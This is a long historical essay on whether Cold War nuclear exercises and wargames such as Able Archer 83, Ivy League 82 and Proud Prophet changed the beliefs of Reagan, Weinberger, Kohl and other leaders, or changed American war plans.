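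In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Simon Miles accepts that relations were very tense but denies that Soviet leaders expected an attack or considered striking first. He traces most of the popular story to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain and gave several versions of his recollections after defecting. Gordievsky linked the alarm to RYaN, a Soviet programme for spotting signs of a coming nuclear attack. Miles argues that RYaN was still far from operational in 1983 and that none of the documents Gordievsky smuggled out connects it directly to Able Archer. Soviet memoirs do not mention the exercise, and officials who named the most dangerous moment of those years chose the downing of a Korean airliner that September.

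The National Security Archive (2018) answered the complaint about Gordievsky with Soviet sources. A former missile officer, Viktor Yesin, recalled that his forces went on combat alert during the exercise. On 19 November 1983 the defence minister, Ustinov, wrote in *Pravda* that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from preparations for a real attack. A Soviet military journal repeated the point the following February. Ustinov was also campaigning against new American missiles in Europe, so the *Pravda* article could be propaganda. The journal article is better evidence because it was confidential and written for officers.

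Part of the disagreement is about how to read the same texts. In July 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told an East German colleague that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". Miles takes this to mean that Andropov understood American restraint. The Archive also quotes his next words, "Maybe I am wrong", and reads them as real doubt. In the 1990 report, Miles emphasises the cautious passages, such as the admission that the depth of Soviet concern was "difficult to gauge", while the Archive emphasises the confident ones.

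Danilevich's denial of a war scare in the General Staff deserves weight, because he worked there and was willing to describe Brezhnev's fear in 1972. But he could not speak with the same authority about the KGB, the air units in Eastern Europe, or Andropov, who was by then general secretary and seriously ill. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev did not remember Able Archer by name, but he told an interviewer that Soviet commanders considered the larger exercises around it the most dangerous.

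These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Some Soviet forces went on an unusual alert, and some officers and intelligence officials were probably afraid. The Archive concedes that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch. The remaining dispute is over how high in the Soviet hierarchy the fear reached, and Miles is right that American analysts' beliefs about that fear cannot settle it.

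In November 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the State Department had quietly removed 15 pages about Able Archer from a 2021 volume of its official history. The pages included Perroots's memorandum and the CIA's response. A federal appeals court had ruled in 2024 that the CIA could withhold the original memorandum, but the ruling did not address deleting the published text. The Archive called the removal the first known case of the department taking declassified documents out of the series. It put copies online, so historians can still read the text, but they cannot check it against the original memorandum.

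### What Reagan knew by January 1984

Edwards writes that Reagan was briefed on 18 November about the Soviet belief that an American first strike might be coming. In his diary entry for that day, Reagan wrote that he thought the Soviets were paranoid and, separately, described a briefing on the American war plan. He did not record being briefed on Soviet fears of a first strike, and he did not mention Able Archer. As Miles notes, Reagan did not name the exercise in his memoir either, though he wrote there that he had begun to realise that many Soviet officials feared an American first strike.

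The known assessments of the Soviet reaction came too late to have shaped the speech. The British wrote theirs in March 1984, and an American intelligence estimate followed in May. The American estimate would not have alarmed Reagan anyway, because it concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent war. The British passed on some of Gordievsky's reports before he defected in 1985, but not systematically.

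Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser from October 1983, did remember telling him about those reports in discussions through 1983 and part of 1984. According to a 1988 record of McFarlane's recollections, also among the deleted pages, Reagan concluded that the Soviets were either paranoid "in strange ways we could not let bother us" or pretending to be afraid. The Archive says that the diary contradicts this, but the two accounts agree about the paranoia. They differ over the response, since in the diary Reagan wanted to reassure the Soviets. The diary is the better source for what he thought that November, because McFarlane was summarising conversations over more than a year, during which Reagan may well have wavered.

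The *Bangor Daily News* argued in a 2013 editorial-page article, drawing on the diary and the memoir, that the scare taught Reagan how fearful Soviet leaders were. That is reasonable if "the scare" means the whole tense year, including the airliner and the angry Soviet statements that followed, but there is much less reason to credit the five days of Able Archer in particular.

### Military strength, domestic politics and Gorbachev

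Jack Matlock, a diplomat who handled Soviet affairs on the National Security Council staff and helped write the January speech, rejected the idea of a reversal. He argued that Reagan had always meant to negotiate once the United States was stronger, and that by 1984 it was. Reagan's statement in April 1982 that "first, we need to restore the balance" supports this view, since it implies a second step. Lettow adds that secret directives of 1982 and early 1983 already listed negotiation among the aims of American policy. In November 1983 the first of the new American missiles were also arriving in Western Europe, which Reagan could regard as proof that the build-up was working.

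Nobody had defined in advance how much strength would be enough, so this explanation would have fitted equally well if Reagan had given the speech a year earlier or later. It better explains why he was willing to negotiate than why he made the offer in January.

Domestic politics better explains the timing. The historian Aaron Donaghy emphasises electoral pressures on Reagan's policy toward Moscow, and January 1984 was the start of an election year in which opponents could portray him as a warmonger. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the peace movement, credits the worldwide campaign against nuclear weapons, including the American freeze movement. The campaign was on Reagan's mind in the spring of 1982, when he began to say that nuclear war could not be won. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983.

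But voters could not have rewarded Reagan for what he said at a secret meeting, and he had already fought his last election by the time of Reykjavik. He also opposed the nuclear freeze throughout. The freeze movement more plausibly affected what he said publicly, and when, than what he believed. A president who already disliked nuclear weapons risked little by telling the protesters that he agreed with their goal.

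Gorbachev's influence is clearest in what came of Reagan's proposals. According to Lettow, the Soviet leaders before Gorbachev were old or ill, and Reagan did not expect to achieve much with them. Reagan's proposals began to produce results only when Gorbachev was willing to make large concessions. The National Security Archive likewise describes Reagan as moving slowly toward détente before 1985 and Gorbachev as making it easier afterwards. Without Gorbachev there would probably have been no treaty in 1987, but he had nothing to do with Reagan's remarks of 1982 or speech of January 1984.

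### How much an exercise could have contributed

Ivy League 82 can have contributed only a little to Reagan's wish for nuclear abolition. He had hated nuclear weapons for decades, and the briefings he heard that winter about Soviet strength led him to rearm. Given the dates, the SIOP briefing and the exercise could at most have helped turn a private hope into a stated goal that March. The growing freeze campaign or an unexpected question from a newspaper editor could have had the same effect.

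Ivy League is a poor explanation for Reagan's move to dialogue, since the speech came almost two years later. The film and the war-plan briefing of November 1983, neither of which was an exercise, are better explanations because Reagan described his reactions to both at the time. They probably made the danger feel closer to a president who already had political and diplomatic reasons to change his tone.

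The case for Ivy League as an explanation would be considerably stronger if a note from March 1982 were found in which Reed, Clark or another aide recorded Reagan linking what he had just seen to eliminating nuclear weapons. Drafts of the April radio address that referred to the exercise would also help. A clear statement by Reagan from before 26 February 1982 that he wanted to eliminate all nuclear weapons would weaken the case.

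The important document for judging Able Archer's effect on Reagan would be an intelligence report he received between 8 and 18 November 1983 about the Soviet alert. If Matlock or anyone else outlined the January 1984 speech before 7 November, the exercise cannot have been the reason for the speech, though it might still have affected the wording.

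## What research on wargames shows about changes of mind

The claims about Brezhnev, Reagan and Weinberger each depend on one or two witnesses. Many less famous people also played political and military games during the Cold War. Researchers questioned some of them and studied records of what others decided. This research gives some idea of how much a game usually changes its players, though it cannot establish what any one leader felt.

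### What counts as learning

In *Learning and foreign policy*, the political scientist Levy (1994) defined learning as a change in what a person believes or how firmly they believe it, or as the development of a new skill or procedure. In each case, the change must come from how the person interprets an experience.

Carter learned procedure from Ivory Item. He asked for a simpler checklist, but there is no evidence that he changed his views on nuclear war. A change in confidence is harder to see. A defence secretary might watch one simulated ceasefire fail and still believe that a nuclear war could stay limited, but less firmly. A vivid game could easily have this effect because it makes one outcome easy to imagine, but the doubt may fade once he thinks it over. A change of basic belief would go further. He would decide that no nuclear war could stay limited and no longer want options for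 fighting one.

A leader's own account of what he learned is not enough to show which of these happened. Levy points out that leaders from Truman in Korea to George Bush in the Gulf War invoked the "lessons of Munich". They may have acted on those lessons or used them to justify what they would have done anyway. The same difficulty applies to Reagan's 1990 memoir, in which he scorns Pentagon officials who thought nuclear war winnable.

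### What the MIT players reported

Between 1958 and 1964 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran nine games in which teams acted as governments in an imaginary crisis while a control team managed the scenario. For *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*, Barringer and Whaley (1965) asked the 148 players what the games had done for them, and 82 replied.

Of the 77 participants who described their involvement, 50 called it extreme or intense. The researchers interviewed 25 in person, and 19 of those had at least a fair memory of their last game, which for some had been several years earlier. In all, 57 of the 82 said they had learned something.

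Barringer and Whaley concluded that the games mostly "sensitized" people, making them more aware of things they already knew. They noted in support that most professional groups rated games highest for their own kind of work. The academics, for example, preferred them for teaching, and the State Department officials for planning policy. The interviews fit this conclusion less well. When asked for something striking that the last game had taught them about policy, 18 of the 25 interviewees could name something, and none said that the game had only emphasised what they knew. They may have learned something new, or they may have forgotten what they thought beforehand.

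In the same survey, 56 of 73 players said that a decision-maker who had played an earlier game would see more alternatives in a similar real crisis. Barringer and Whaley also asked the players fourteen questions about situations taken from the games, such as which American policy was most likely and how things would turn out. But people who had played the game in question gave much the same answers as people who had played only other games, and the differences were not statistically significant.

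The researchers took this as reassurance that a game does not narrow a player's choices later. It is equally good evidence that the games had no visible effect on what the players expected. But the test was weak. Only 8 to 17 of the respondents had played any one game, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. Everyone in the comparison had played at least one game, and the questions were about what the United States would probably do, not what the player would want it to do.

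The larger problem is that nobody had asked the players these questions before they played. Barringer and Whaley also warned that they were not tracing cause and effect, and MIT was assessing its own games. To measure a change of belief, researchers would have to question officials before a game, just afterwards and again some months later. They would also need a second group who read the same facts in a briefing paper but did not play. Otherwise they could not separate the effect of playing from the effect of learning the casualty figures, which is also the difficulty with Brezhnev in 1972. Neither the MIT survey nor the later work on Cold War game records includes such measurements for senior officials.

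### The Berlin games of 1961

Schelling's first Berlin game ran from 8 to 11 September 1961, less than a month after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. Two teams of about four people each, from the State Department, the Defense Department and the White House, played four moves, according to the Hoover Institution's *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* (1961). Another Berlin game followed at Camp David from 29 September to 1 October.

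An organiser of such games, very probably Schelling, said in an interview with WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that he had at first thought it would be easy to invent situations that escalated to the brink of nuclear war. The first game he worked on was meant to study what happened at Strategic Air Command headquarters, on the assumption that a war over Berlin would become nuclear almost at once. After many games, he said, nothing much had ever happened at the headquarters, because the wars rarely came close to any use of nuclear weapons.

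He gave several reasons. Players on both teams felt strongly that American and Soviet troops should never shoot at each other, and the red team preferred to send East Germans. The control team fed both sides false information to provoke them, but this rarely worked. He thought senior American officials could not bring themselves to be reckless even in a game, and that they expected the Soviets to be just as careful.

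Much of what the players learned was practical. They found that speed often mattered more than size, since a platoon that arrived within a day could do a job that would need a company later. In another game, American, British, French and West German players tested an agreement that fixed in advance what the allies would do at each stage of a crisis. After two and a half days they agreed that it had mainly shifted their argument from what to do next to which stage they had reached.

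The clearest change of belief in the interview is the organiser's own. Over many games, he came to think that escalation was "hard to get going". Twenty-two years later, players reportedly drew nearly the opposite lesson from Proud Prophet, an unscripted game with Schelling in charge of the control team. Both lessons could be sound for the crises in question, but anyone who had seen only one of the games would probably have generalised too far.

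John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had played Schelling's games, said during the Cuban missile crisis that it "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, repeats the remark as evidence that games resemble real crises. The remark is good evidence that McNaughton recognised the games' pressures in the crisis, but it does not show that the games had changed his advice.

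### Why players held back

In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) looked for the sources of nuclear restraint in the records of 26 American games from 1958 to 1972. The records include the players' long discussions of their decisions after each game. Governments rarely release such records of real crises, but the game records were easier to declassify because their secrets were mostly details of weapons.

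Pauly searched the records for five kinds of reasons not to use nuclear weapons. Players mentioned deterrence, meaning fear of retaliation, in twelve games. In nine, they said nuclear weapons were unnecessary or would not work as well as conventional ones, and in eight they worried about the country's reputation. They raised ethical objections in only three games and worried about setting a precedent in one.

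These numbers are uncertain, because Ludvik, who reviewed the study, found about a quarter of the classifications debatable. In a 1972 game called EPSILON, for example, players saw no real role for nuclear weapons in the limited fighting, and nobody would promise that using them would not lead to escalation. Pauly counted this as deterrence, though seeing no role for the weapons is a practical objection. Ludvik also wanted to know more about the scenarios. The record of the earliest game is labelled only as a crisis in Poland, and if the Soviet army was only crushing an uprising there, the Americans' decision not to use nuclear weapons is unsurprising.

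The low count for ethics may also mislead, because people can have moral reasons but argue in practical terms, especially in front of colleagues. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), an article on games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, notes that many of the people there had fled from or lived through the Second World War and did not take nuclear war lightly. Still, Ludvik is right that these officials would probably have mentioned a strong taboo more often if one had governed their thinking.

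Pauly's evidence concerns caution during play. It does not show that the games made anyone cautious, since the players could have been cautious already. Researchers can, however, use games to observe a person changing a decision. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, value games because a researcher can watch a player prepare an attack, receive a threat and reconsider, which outsiders almost never see in real life. Such observations do not show whether the player keeps the new judgement after returning to work.

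### How the choice of players affects the result

Pauly found that the officials and other experts in the games he studied were much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s. His title refers to "leaders", which overstates the seniority of the players in some of the games. The set includes games from the MIT series, in which fewer than half of the 148 players worked for the government and only one was on the president's staff.

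Senior players are sometimes less cautious than those who rank below them. In his book *The Bomb* (2020), the journalist Fred Kaplan described a game that Barack Obama's officials played twice. In the game, Russia invaded a Baltic country and then fired a low-yield nuclear weapon at NATO forces. The deputies, who rank just below the heads of their departments, chose to keep fighting with conventional weapons. The cabinet-level principals responded to the same strike by choosing to fire a nuclear weapon at Belarus, which had taken no part in the war.

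Kaplan's account is second-hand, and with only one meeting at each level, the effect of rank can't be separated from that of personality. The principals may have felt more responsible for showing allies that the United States would keep its promises, or a few forceful people may have persuaded the others. Either way, a government that had played the game only with deputies would have misjudged what its cabinet would do. The same problem seriously limits exercises like Ivy League 82, in which a former official stood in for the president.

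Groups of officials also differ in experiments outside wargames. *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (Peace Research Center Prague, 2025) describes an experiment in which public opinion affected the nuclear preferences of British government officials but had no statistically significant effect on American officials or members of the British parliament.

Results of the same game can vary a lot even when the groups playing it do not differ in rank. Researchers gave one imaginary crisis to 115 groups of players in several countries. No group used nuclear weapons in the opening scenario, but the share that put nuclear forces on alert ranged from none of seven groups at Tufts University to seven of twelve in Argentina and two of three in Bangkok. With so few groups in each place, some of that variation must be due to chance, and a cabinet that plays once cannot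 know whether its result was typical.

### Whether designers can build in the lesson

A sceptic can object that players learn whatever a wargame's designers put into it. The designers choose the crisis, the forces and how the enemy tends to behave, and the control team decides what each move achieves. Designers who want players to fear escalation can write a scenario in which every attempt to stop the war fails.

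There is some evidence for this. When Barringer and Whaley asked what had been unreal about the MIT games, 38 of 74 players named the way the control team had guided events, far more than named anything else. The RAND article compares two 1950s games that had different designs and ended with opposite decisions about nuclear weapons. *Politically unthinkable*, an article on the scenarios behind nuclear planning and wargames, argues that such scenarios leave out a political dimension visible in real crises between nuclear states. If this is right, even an honest designer can mislead players by making the military problem clear and leaving the politics vague.

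However, players do not always act as a game's designers intend. One of MIT's DETEX games, a Navy-sponsored series on deterrence, was designed "to maximize the attractiveness and minimize the risk" of using small nuclear weapons. According to the record that Ludvik quotes, the American team never saw how nuclear bombing could deter further attack, and did not use the weapons. The control team's false reports in the Berlin games also failed to steer the players. In the MIT survey, 25 of 77 respondents said they had taken more risks than they would have expected to and only 9 said they had taken fewer, so the players were not simply being timid because someone was watching.

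Barringer and Whaley suggest that designers have trouble because people asked to accept an unfamiliar scenario tend to fall back on their assumptions about the real world. This protects players from some manipulation, but it also means that a team can finish a game with the same mistaken beliefs about the enemy it started with, as Americans playing Soviets may have done in both the Berlin games and Proud Prophet.

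The DETEX result answers only part of the objection, because a designer has more control over events than over decisions. The planners of Ivy League 82 could script the Soviet attack, but no designer can make a player who is free to choose order a nuclear strike. When players choose against the design, as they did in DETEX, their choice is therefore better evidence about a real war than a scripted catastrophe is.

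In *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) recommend wargames for studying rare events that are hard to observe otherwise. Researchers can use old records or run new games. With new games, they can repeat a crisis and change one element at a time to see how much of the result came from the game's design. The MIT players had asked for something similar in 1964, with many replays of a standard scenario and fixed rules for the control team, but they thought the games of their day were too cumbersome and expensive for this.

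## Whether leaders' reactions changed the war plans

A leader whose beliefs changed after an exercise still had to get the war plan changed. A U.S. president could sign a directive, which the secretary of defense would turn into more detailed guidance. Officers of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff in Omaha then chose the targets and assigned the weapons. Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, found that no civilian was responsible for checking their work against the directive. Until the mid-1980s, a president could therefore sign a new policy without the plan changing much.

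### The options in Reagan's briefing

The outline for Reagan's February 1982 briefing included choices he did not really have. The National Security Archive compares the outline with a later account of the war plan by Frank Miller, who directed strategic policy in Weinberger's office.

| Option in the outline | Purpose | What Reagan had, by later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| City withhold | To spare cities, perhaps including Moscow | An attack that would have destroyed them anyway |
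| Launch under attack | To let him fire missiles before Soviet warheads landed | A launch that Omaha treated as virtually automatic |
| Smaller attack options | To strike one kind of target, such as nuclear forces | Attacks that Soviet leaders could not have told from a major one |

An order to withhold attacks on cities protects only what the planners have classified as part of a city. According to Miller, the Omaha staff defined "city" in a way that meant every withheld city would have been destroyed. In a hypothetical case, planners might count a city's factories and housing as the city but list its airfield, rail yard and army headquarters as military targets. If the president ordered them to spare the city, they would remove the weapons aimed at the factories, but the weapons aimed at the military targets would still destroy it.

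Those weapons would also damage the area around their targets. In the early 1950s, analysts at the RAND Corporation expected a five-megaton bomb to start a firestorm reaching four miles from the explosion. Most warheads of the 1980s were much smaller, but several of them in and around a city could burn most of it. The planners' damage estimates still largely left out fire, so they might have understated the danger to the city.

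This defeated the purpose of the withhold. NSDD-13, the nuclear weapons directive Reagan had signed in October 1981, provided for sparing some political and economic targets to give Soviet leaders a reason to settle. They could hardly have recognised this restraint if the cities Reagan meant to spare were burning.

The directive also conflicted with the Omaha staff's approach to launch under attack. It said that the United States should not "rely on" launching on warning in an "irrevocable manner", and it was meant to keep Soviet planners uncertain. The Omaha staff regarded the matter as strictly military. "Virtually automatic" probably means that officers had built the plan on the assumption that the order to launch would come, which would have made it hard for a president to wait. It probably doesn't mean that they would have fired without an order.

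A president who chose to launch might also have misjudged the size of the attack. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command whom the Archive cites, wrote that the option began as a launch of land-based Minuteman missiles and later grew to include large numbers of bombers and submarine missiles. It is unclear whether the option had grown this way before Reagan's briefing.

The smaller options also took time to prepare. After a surprise attack, even a limited one, Reagan could have responded immediately only with the major attack options. These apparently used hundreds of bombers and missiles, perhaps more than a thousand. Miller called the plans "absolutely inconsistent with the intent of national nuclear policy".

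### How far to trust Miller

Almost all of this depends on Miller's account, which he wrote for a memoir that General Lee Butler, the last head of Strategic Air Command, published in 2016. Miller had led the effort to reform the plan, so he had a reason to make the old one look as bad as possible. Butler, who had run the targeting staff himself, gives the account some support by including it. The political scientist Peter Feaver, whom the Archive also quotes, wrote that secrecy hid "serious errors or deviations from national strategy". He was describing targeting policy in general, so his remark makes Miller's story more plausible but doesn't confirm what Miller said about withholds or launch under attack. According to Burr, the documents that could settle the matter remain classified.

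Brzezinski found the options produced under NSDM-242 too large. After PD-59, Harold Brown issued detailed guidance that treated individual targets as "building blocks" from which planners could assemble an attack of any size. The commanders followed this guidance loosely at best, and the options they produced were all large.

This does not prove that the officers in Omaha set out to defy the president. Civilian guidance on limited options was vague, perhaps because nobody could think of many realistic ones. Planners may also have thought that a broad definition of "city" would make it harder to destroy their long list of military targets with high confidence. Even so, they were making a decision that the president believed was his. The Soviet General Staff had kept a similar problem from its political leaders when it adjusted its models to make nuclear war look less destructive.

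The war plan is a poor guide to what a leader felt. If Reagan had left the briefing determined to spare Soviet cities, he would have had no reason to ask for a change, because the outline already listed an option to spare them. The briefing might have horrified him, but it could also have reassured him about how much control he had.

### Weinberger and the smaller options

Weinberger eventually helped close the gap. Miller had begun to notice the inconsistencies by about 1982 but could do little about them for several years. He then assembled a group of analysts in the Pentagon who gained access to targeting data that civilians had not seen before. They discovered that the planners in Omaha had created no limited options and no true withholds. By the autumn of 1986, with Weinberger's support, they had drafted guidance for a withhold that would actually spare cities and for a completely new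 set of limited options. They also revised the rules for launch under attack and for weapons held in reserve.

Miller's group also removed overlaps between war plans that had barely been checked against each other. American pilots in Europe had orders to attack targets that other commands were already going to hit, so they might have flown into nuclear strikes by their own side.

The Archive says that the new limited options became available in the late 1980s, after Weinberger insisted on them. The same group of civilians also achieved deep cuts in the number of strategic weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's review of Kaplan's *The Bomb*.

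After Proud Prophet, Weinberger went on to demand the means to make limited nuclear strikes. That is hard to reconcile with Bracken's account, in which the game turned him against irresponsible strategic ideas.

The game may have changed much less than Bracken believed. According to an official history by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA, 2019), Weinberger issued a new nuclear employment policy in July 1983, within weeks of the game's main phase. The policy let planners fit an attack to what they thought the Soviets intended, which in theory would help the United States control escalation and end the war while "decisively defeating" the Soviet Union. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Weinberger had just given up on controlling a nuclear war.

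The July policy, however, had long been in preparation. It grew out of a targeting review under Carter and a study by William Lee, an analyst at the agency, which the Joint Chiefs accepted in the spring of 1982. Weinberger may have signed the policy because it was ready, without asking whether the game had undermined it. His signature counts against the claim that he abandoned the old ideas at once, but it does not rule out that he changed his mind more slowly.

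The agency also claims in its history that Lee's work made controlled nuclear war "a technical possibility". But Miller's group later found that the planners in Omaha had still not produced any limited options. Like Reagan's briefers in 1982, the agency was describing the written policy rather than the actual war plans.

Alternatively, Weinberger may have wanted smaller options because of what happened in the game. He could have concluded from how the simulated war escalated that the steps were too large and the signals too confusing. He might then have wanted attacks that a frightened enemy could recognise as small, and a withhold that would really leave Moscow standing, even if he hoped never to use either. Lawfare's (2020) review of Kaplan's book describes the underlying problem as planning an attack large enough to terrify the enemy but clearly recognisable as limited, and Proud Prophet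 would have shown Weinberger how hard that was.

There is no direct evidence for this reading, though it is psychologically plausible and fits the order of events. Miller knew about the problem before the game, and none of the accounts of the reform mentions Proud Prophet. His group could also make its case without the game, since the plan did not do what three presidents had ordered. Weinberger could support them on that ground alone, whatever he thought about the chances of keeping a nuclear war limited.

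Towards the end of Reagan's first term, General Bennie Davis, the head of Strategic Air Command in Omaha, also pressed for alternatives. He proposed using accurate non-nuclear weapons against some strategic targets, so that the United States would be less likely to use nuclear weapons early. He pointed to better guidance systems and the prospect of arms reductions. Burr suggests that the freeze movement and the problems Miller was finding may also have contributed. How Weinberger responded is unknown.

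In 1986, a few weeks before the Reykjavik summit, the National Security Council staff prepared a new national security directive that still called for the ability "to control escalation, and to prevail" if deterrence failed. More cautiously, it told planners not to assume that they would automatically receive authority to use nuclear weapons. It also suggested that conventional attacks on Soviet nuclear forces might help to end a war.

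Weinberger's reform most likely continued a long effort to make the war plan follow presidential policy. Proud Prophet may have made him more determined to support that effort. The case for the game's influence would be much stronger if a note from Weinberger or Miller gave it as a reason for the reform.

### NSDD-55

The clearest policy to follow Ivy League 82 was NSDD-55, "Enduring Government Leadership", a directive Reagan signed in September 1982. It adopted the Nine Lives idea of dispersing and hiding the president's possible successors. The National Security Archive says the text is still highly classified and relies on Reed's memoir for this detail.

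The exercise and the policy are fairly closely connected, since Reagan made the arrangement national policy six months after officials rehearsed it. But work on it had begun under Carter, so Reagan might have signed a similar directive without Ivy League. The exercise probably helped officials decide how the arrangement should work.

The directive reveals little about Reagan's feelings. Administration officials believed that a protected line of succession could deter a war as effectively as new weapons, because Soviet leaders would gain less from killing the president. Both someone horrified by nuclear war and someone who expected to fight one could accept that argument. Reagan disliked nuclear weapons but still approved detailed plans for the government to survive their use.

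### West Germany and WINTEX-CIMEX 89

West Germany had no nuclear weapons of its own, but NATO's planners assumed that much of a nuclear war in Europe would take place on German soil. West German politicians therefore had a different reason to object to an exercise. Neuer Weg (1989), a journal of East Germany's ruling party, reported that in February NATO had simulated the first use of nuclear weapons and then further nuclear strikes in WINTEX-CIMEX 89, a command post exercise.

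The journal was hostile to NATO, but the West German press also reported nuclear strikes in the exercise. According to Der Spiegel's *Wir Europäer sollen uns opfern* ("We Europeans are supposed to sacrifice ourselves", 1989), the scenario alarmed politicians in Chancellor Helmut Kohl's coalition. The Americans wanted to use 17 nuclear weapons in Central Europe and largely spare the Soviet Union, because they feared retaliation. An American official could see this as a limited war, but the Germans would have faced nuclear explosions in or near their own country.

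According to a well-known story, Kohl pulled his government out of a nuclear exercise. The story comes from Willy Wimmer, a member of parliament from Kohl's party, who told it at a conference in June 2009. The International Association of Lawyers Against Nuclear Arms (IALANA), which had helped organise the conference, published his account in a press statement, *Atombombeneinsätze gegen ostdeutsche Städte?* (2009). Wimmer said he was playing the defence minister in the government's bunker near Ahrweiler when NATO headquarters asked for German consent to nuclear strikes on East German targets, including Dresden and another large city.

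Wimmer said he was horrified and refused to take part in planning the strikes, even in an exercise. He contacted Kohl, who ordered the government's representatives to withdraw at once, four days before the end. NATO finished the exercise without them, and the public heard nothing about it.

The press statement dates the withdrawal to 1986 and calls the exercise WINTEX/FALLEX, though retellings often place it in 1989. Wimmer could have got the year wrong after two decades. The Bundestag's *Manöver und Abschußübungen mit den landgestützten nuklearen Mittelstreckenraketen Pershing II* (1989) shows that he was parliamentary state secretary for defence in December 1989, and someone in that post would have been an obvious choice to play the minister. But he also said that more of these exercises took place in the following years, until they ended in 1990, which fits 1986 much better because 1989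 would leave almost no time for them. A German or NATO record from the time is needed to confirm the withdrawal, and there is no good reason to treat it as part of WINTEX-CIMEX 89.

If Wimmer's account is accurate, it is unusually direct evidence that an exercise led a head of government to act. Kohl did not take part himself but reacted to a report from a stand-in, and the specific request to bomb German cities seems to have been enough to prompt him. He changed his government's part in the exercise, but Wimmer did not say that NATO altered its targets, and the exercises continued.

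Kohl's decision in early February 1989 to put off developing a West German short-range missile probably had nothing to do with the exercise. He made it after a public outcry about the missile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Outcry, Bonn Suspends Plans for New Missile*, and may have done so before the exercise started. The missile was probably KOLAS, which Neuer Weg described as having a range of just under 500 kilometres and being able to carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. East Germany called the project a provocation, coming just before talks in Vienna on conventional weapons.

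The larger dispute that spring was over a successor to the Lance, an American short-range missile based in West Germany. Kohl wanted to postpone the decision, and NATO leaders agreed to do so at their summit in Brussels on 29–30 May. His government had reasons to postpone it that did not depend on the exercise. Under the 1987 treaty, the longer-range American missiles would be gone by 1991, and most of the land-based missiles left in West Germany would not have the range to reach far beyond East Germany and its neighbours.

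Judging by the dates, the exercise could have had some influence. Der Spiegel's article appeared on 24 April, and three days later Kohl made a statement to parliament, listed in the Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 11/140* (1989). But the statement covered the government's future work in general, and politicians already worried about short-range missiles would naturally have found the scenario alarming. The exercise may have hardened their position or given them a vivid example to use against the Americans. A coalition paper from that March or April citing the 17 simulated weapons as a reason to delay the new missile would show that the exercise had a greater effect.

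## Why top leaders rarely play

Before 1989, some officials had a different concern about the WINTEX exercises, that the players in Washington were not senior enough. On 22 March 1983 senior American officials met to discuss WINTEX-CIMEX 83. In the exercise, NATO had fully mobilised, approved requests to use nuclear weapons and moved to DEFCON 1, the highest American state of alert. Notes and slides published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that Weinberger's representatives wanted "higher level players" in Washington next time. General Stilwell, who had written a year earlier that Reagan's presence was not essential to Ivy League 82, said that taking an alliance from crisis to war was demanding and needed practice. A later slide included requests for more political input from Washington and quicker answers when NATO consulted it.

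Some of the delay would have occurred no matter who was playing, because NATO's equipment rejected 251 of the 522 teletype messages that the Pentagon sent to the alliance's headquarters in Belgium. But according to the slides, American nuclear play had also "caused confusion," and there was a possible lack of control over nuclear procedures. In a war, the president and the secretary of defense would have had to deal with both of these problems.

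Leaders seldom recorded why they stayed away from such exercises. Most explanations are inferences from what they and their staffs did.

### Giving away a decision

A leader who plays shows other people how he might decide in a war. According to the National Security Archive, Reagan's top advisers wondered before he took office whether he would order retaliation on warning of a Soviet missile strike. If Reagan, instead of Rogers, had played the president on 4 March 1982 and had hesitated, everyone in the room would have learned something that the United States badly wanted to keep from Moscow. Carter had dealt with this problem by telling almost nobody what he decided when he played.

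Blackwell found that Soviet planners expected a war in Europe to turn nuclear quickly because that regularly happened in NATO's exercises. They were inferring Western intentions from scripted scenarios, and a president's own choice in an exercise would have seemed a much better guide.

Allies also learn from exercises. West German politicians were alarmed by what the American side wanted to do in the WINTEX-CIMEX 89 simulation. If the president himself had asked to use 17 nuclear weapons in Central Europe, his staff could not have told the Germans that it was only an official's idea.

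British secrecy about an earlier exercise may reflect the same concern. In a review of Peter Hennessy's book *The Secret State*, Leith noted that the declassified record of INVALUABLE, a 1968 exercise, stops when NATO's supreme commander in Europe asks for permission to use nuclear weapons. The rest was still classified. The government may have been protecting its procedures, but the withheld section also covers the decision on whether to grant that request.

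Leaders could not rely on secrecy. The *Wall Street Journal* got the story of Ivy League 82 within three weeks from officials who were supposed to keep it secret. The following year, Weinberger reportedly hid his part in Proud Prophet, partly because he feared a leak would alert the Soviet Union.

McNamara had kept top leaders further away from gaming. He opposed Schelling's proposal for a superpower crisis exercise under Kennedy, though his reasons are unclear. He is very unlikely to have objected to all such games, because Schelling ran a series of them with Pentagon backing between September 1961 and October 1963. Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017), by the arms control specialist Joshua Pollack, describes games at Camp David that ran from Friday to Sunday. The first four were about Berlin. The most senior official involved was Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's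 brother.

Robert Kennedy was one of the president's closest advisers during the Cuban missile crisis and could have passed on what he learned from the games, but nobody has shown that they influenced his advice. After the last game, around Halloween 1963, Schelling persuaded him that similar games might help with social problems such as desegregation, and Robert Kennedy promised to put the idea to the president. No one knows whether the brothers discussed it. John Kennedy was killed three weeks later, and the series did not continue under Johnson.

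### The missing players of Able Archer 83

An exercise can also look like preparation for war, especially if the people who would order the attack take part. Robert McFarlane gave this as the reason Reagan and others stayed out of Able Archer 83, the NATO exercise at the centre of the later argument over a Soviet war scare.

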